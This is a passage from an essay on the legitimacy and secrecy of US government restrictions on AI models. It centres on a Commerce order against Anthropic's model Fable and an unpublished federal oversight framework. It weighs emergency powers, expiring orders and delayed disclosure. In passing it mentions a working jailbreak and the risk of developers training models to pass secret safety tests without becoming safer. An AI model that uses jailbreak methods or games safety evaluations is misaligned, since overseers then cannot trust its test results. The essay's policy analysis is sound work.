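Lazar goes further, arguing that people must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority, because otherwise they can't hold anyone to account or really authorise what is done in their name. He thinks governments and companies owe an explanation to the whole political community, as well as to the person a decision affects. So even if Commerce had told Anthropic everything in private, it would still have owed the public some account of its standard.

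The federal framework does badly on this requirement. The administration finished it around the start of August, but MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration did not say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that the White House said it would keep the framework secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Americans therefore can't tell whether officials are too strict, too lenient or about right.

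### The case for acting informally

The administration's defenders make a serious argument that officials who believed hospitals and power stations were in danger could not reasonably wait for a statute. Once someone finds a way to turn a public model into a weapon, criminals may be using that method within a day. Congress had discussed licensing since 2023 and still had not passed a law by June 2026.

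They also had good reasons not to explain themselves fully. Publishing a working jailbreak would give it to every attacker who hadn't yet found it. Publishing the test questions would let developers train a model to pass them without making it any safer. A detailed account of what worried the NSA might also reveal unfixed weaknesses in American computers. Informal restrictions can also be less severe than legal ones. Lutnick's lasted less than three weeks, whereas a licensing agency might still be refusing models in 30 years, long after the danger had passed.

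John Locke defended something similar in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He thought rulers need the power to act for the public good without legal permission, and sometimes even against the law, because legislatures are slow and can't foresee everything. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, which few people would say should wait for a statute.

But in Locke's example, everyone in the street can see the fire, and once it is out they can judge whether the ruler acted sensibly. Hardly anyone could see the danger from Fable, and people who may have been looking at the same evidence disagreed about whether there was any danger. Locke's argument therefore supports acting quickly more than it supports keeping the reasons secret afterwards.

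### Orders that expire

Officials can act quickly and still follow legal rules, because Congress can write the procedure before anyone knows what the next emergency will be. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm, but the order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. If the same limit had applied to Lutnick's order, the order would have lapsed on 26 June, when Fable was still offline. To keep it in force, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Fable was more dangerous than the models Commerce had left alone.

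Time limits can become a formality. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. A time limit works better if each renewal requires new evidence and must come from someone other than the official who issued the order.

The government's evidence may be secret, but a judge can examine it in private. The risk is that judges who hear only the government will tend to agree with it, a common criticism of the US court that approves secret surveillance. Britain has tried to reduce this risk in some security cases by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. They normally can't discuss that evidence with the person, who may be the only one able to explain it. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under strict control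 orders must at least learn enough about the case against them to give their advocate useful instructions.

Sharing secret evidence should be easier with AI companies than with suspected terrorists. A suspected terrorist might use the evidence to escape or to find an informant, but Anthropic needed to see the jailbreak in order to fix it. Most of the reasons for hiding it from the public were also reasons to show it to the company's engineers. A closed hearing could have tested Anthropic's claim that other models were just as capable, without giving the method to anyone who might misuse it. The government would still have to hide some evidence from the company, such as the name of a spy, and a special advocate would help in those cases.

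The public can wait longer than the company to learn why officials restricted a model, but officials should eventually publish their reasons. Researchers who find a security flaw often tell the manufacturer privately and wait about 90 days before publishing the details, to give it time to fix the problem. Officials could likewise publish their reasons once the developer had repaired the model. Publishing months later doesn't help customers who have already lost the service, but it lets voters judge the decision, and officials who expect to publish their reasons will be more careful.

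The government could publish general thresholds now. De Mooy points out that US export rules have long stated publicly which encryption and computers they cover, for example by the length of the encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests publicly describing the AI abilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests for them secret. A dangerous ability is harder to specify than a key length, so such a threshold would be vaguer, but developers could still plan around it and judges could still apply it.

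The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a useful rule for such compromises in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Governments may keep some things secret, but they should decide in public what to keep secret. Congress could openly debate whether to hide test questions and for how long, but it can't have that debate about a framework if nobody will say which parts need to be secret.

A statute wouldn't guarantee any of this. If Congress merely said that the Commerce Secretary may block any model he considers dangerous, his legal authority would be clear, but developers would know no more than before about what he wanted. He could still act on a grudge, and developers would have a harder time challenging him in court.

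Congress had provided no emergency procedure for AI by June 2026, so officials who sincerely believed that Fable was dangerous had to rely on existing law. Relying on a doubtful law for a few days may have been justified, provided that they told Anthropic exactly what was wrong and let someone independent check their claim. The same reasoning doesn't justify the secret framework, which the president ordered in June and which was still unpublished in October. Four months is long enough to write down which abilities lead to a review and how a company can appeal.
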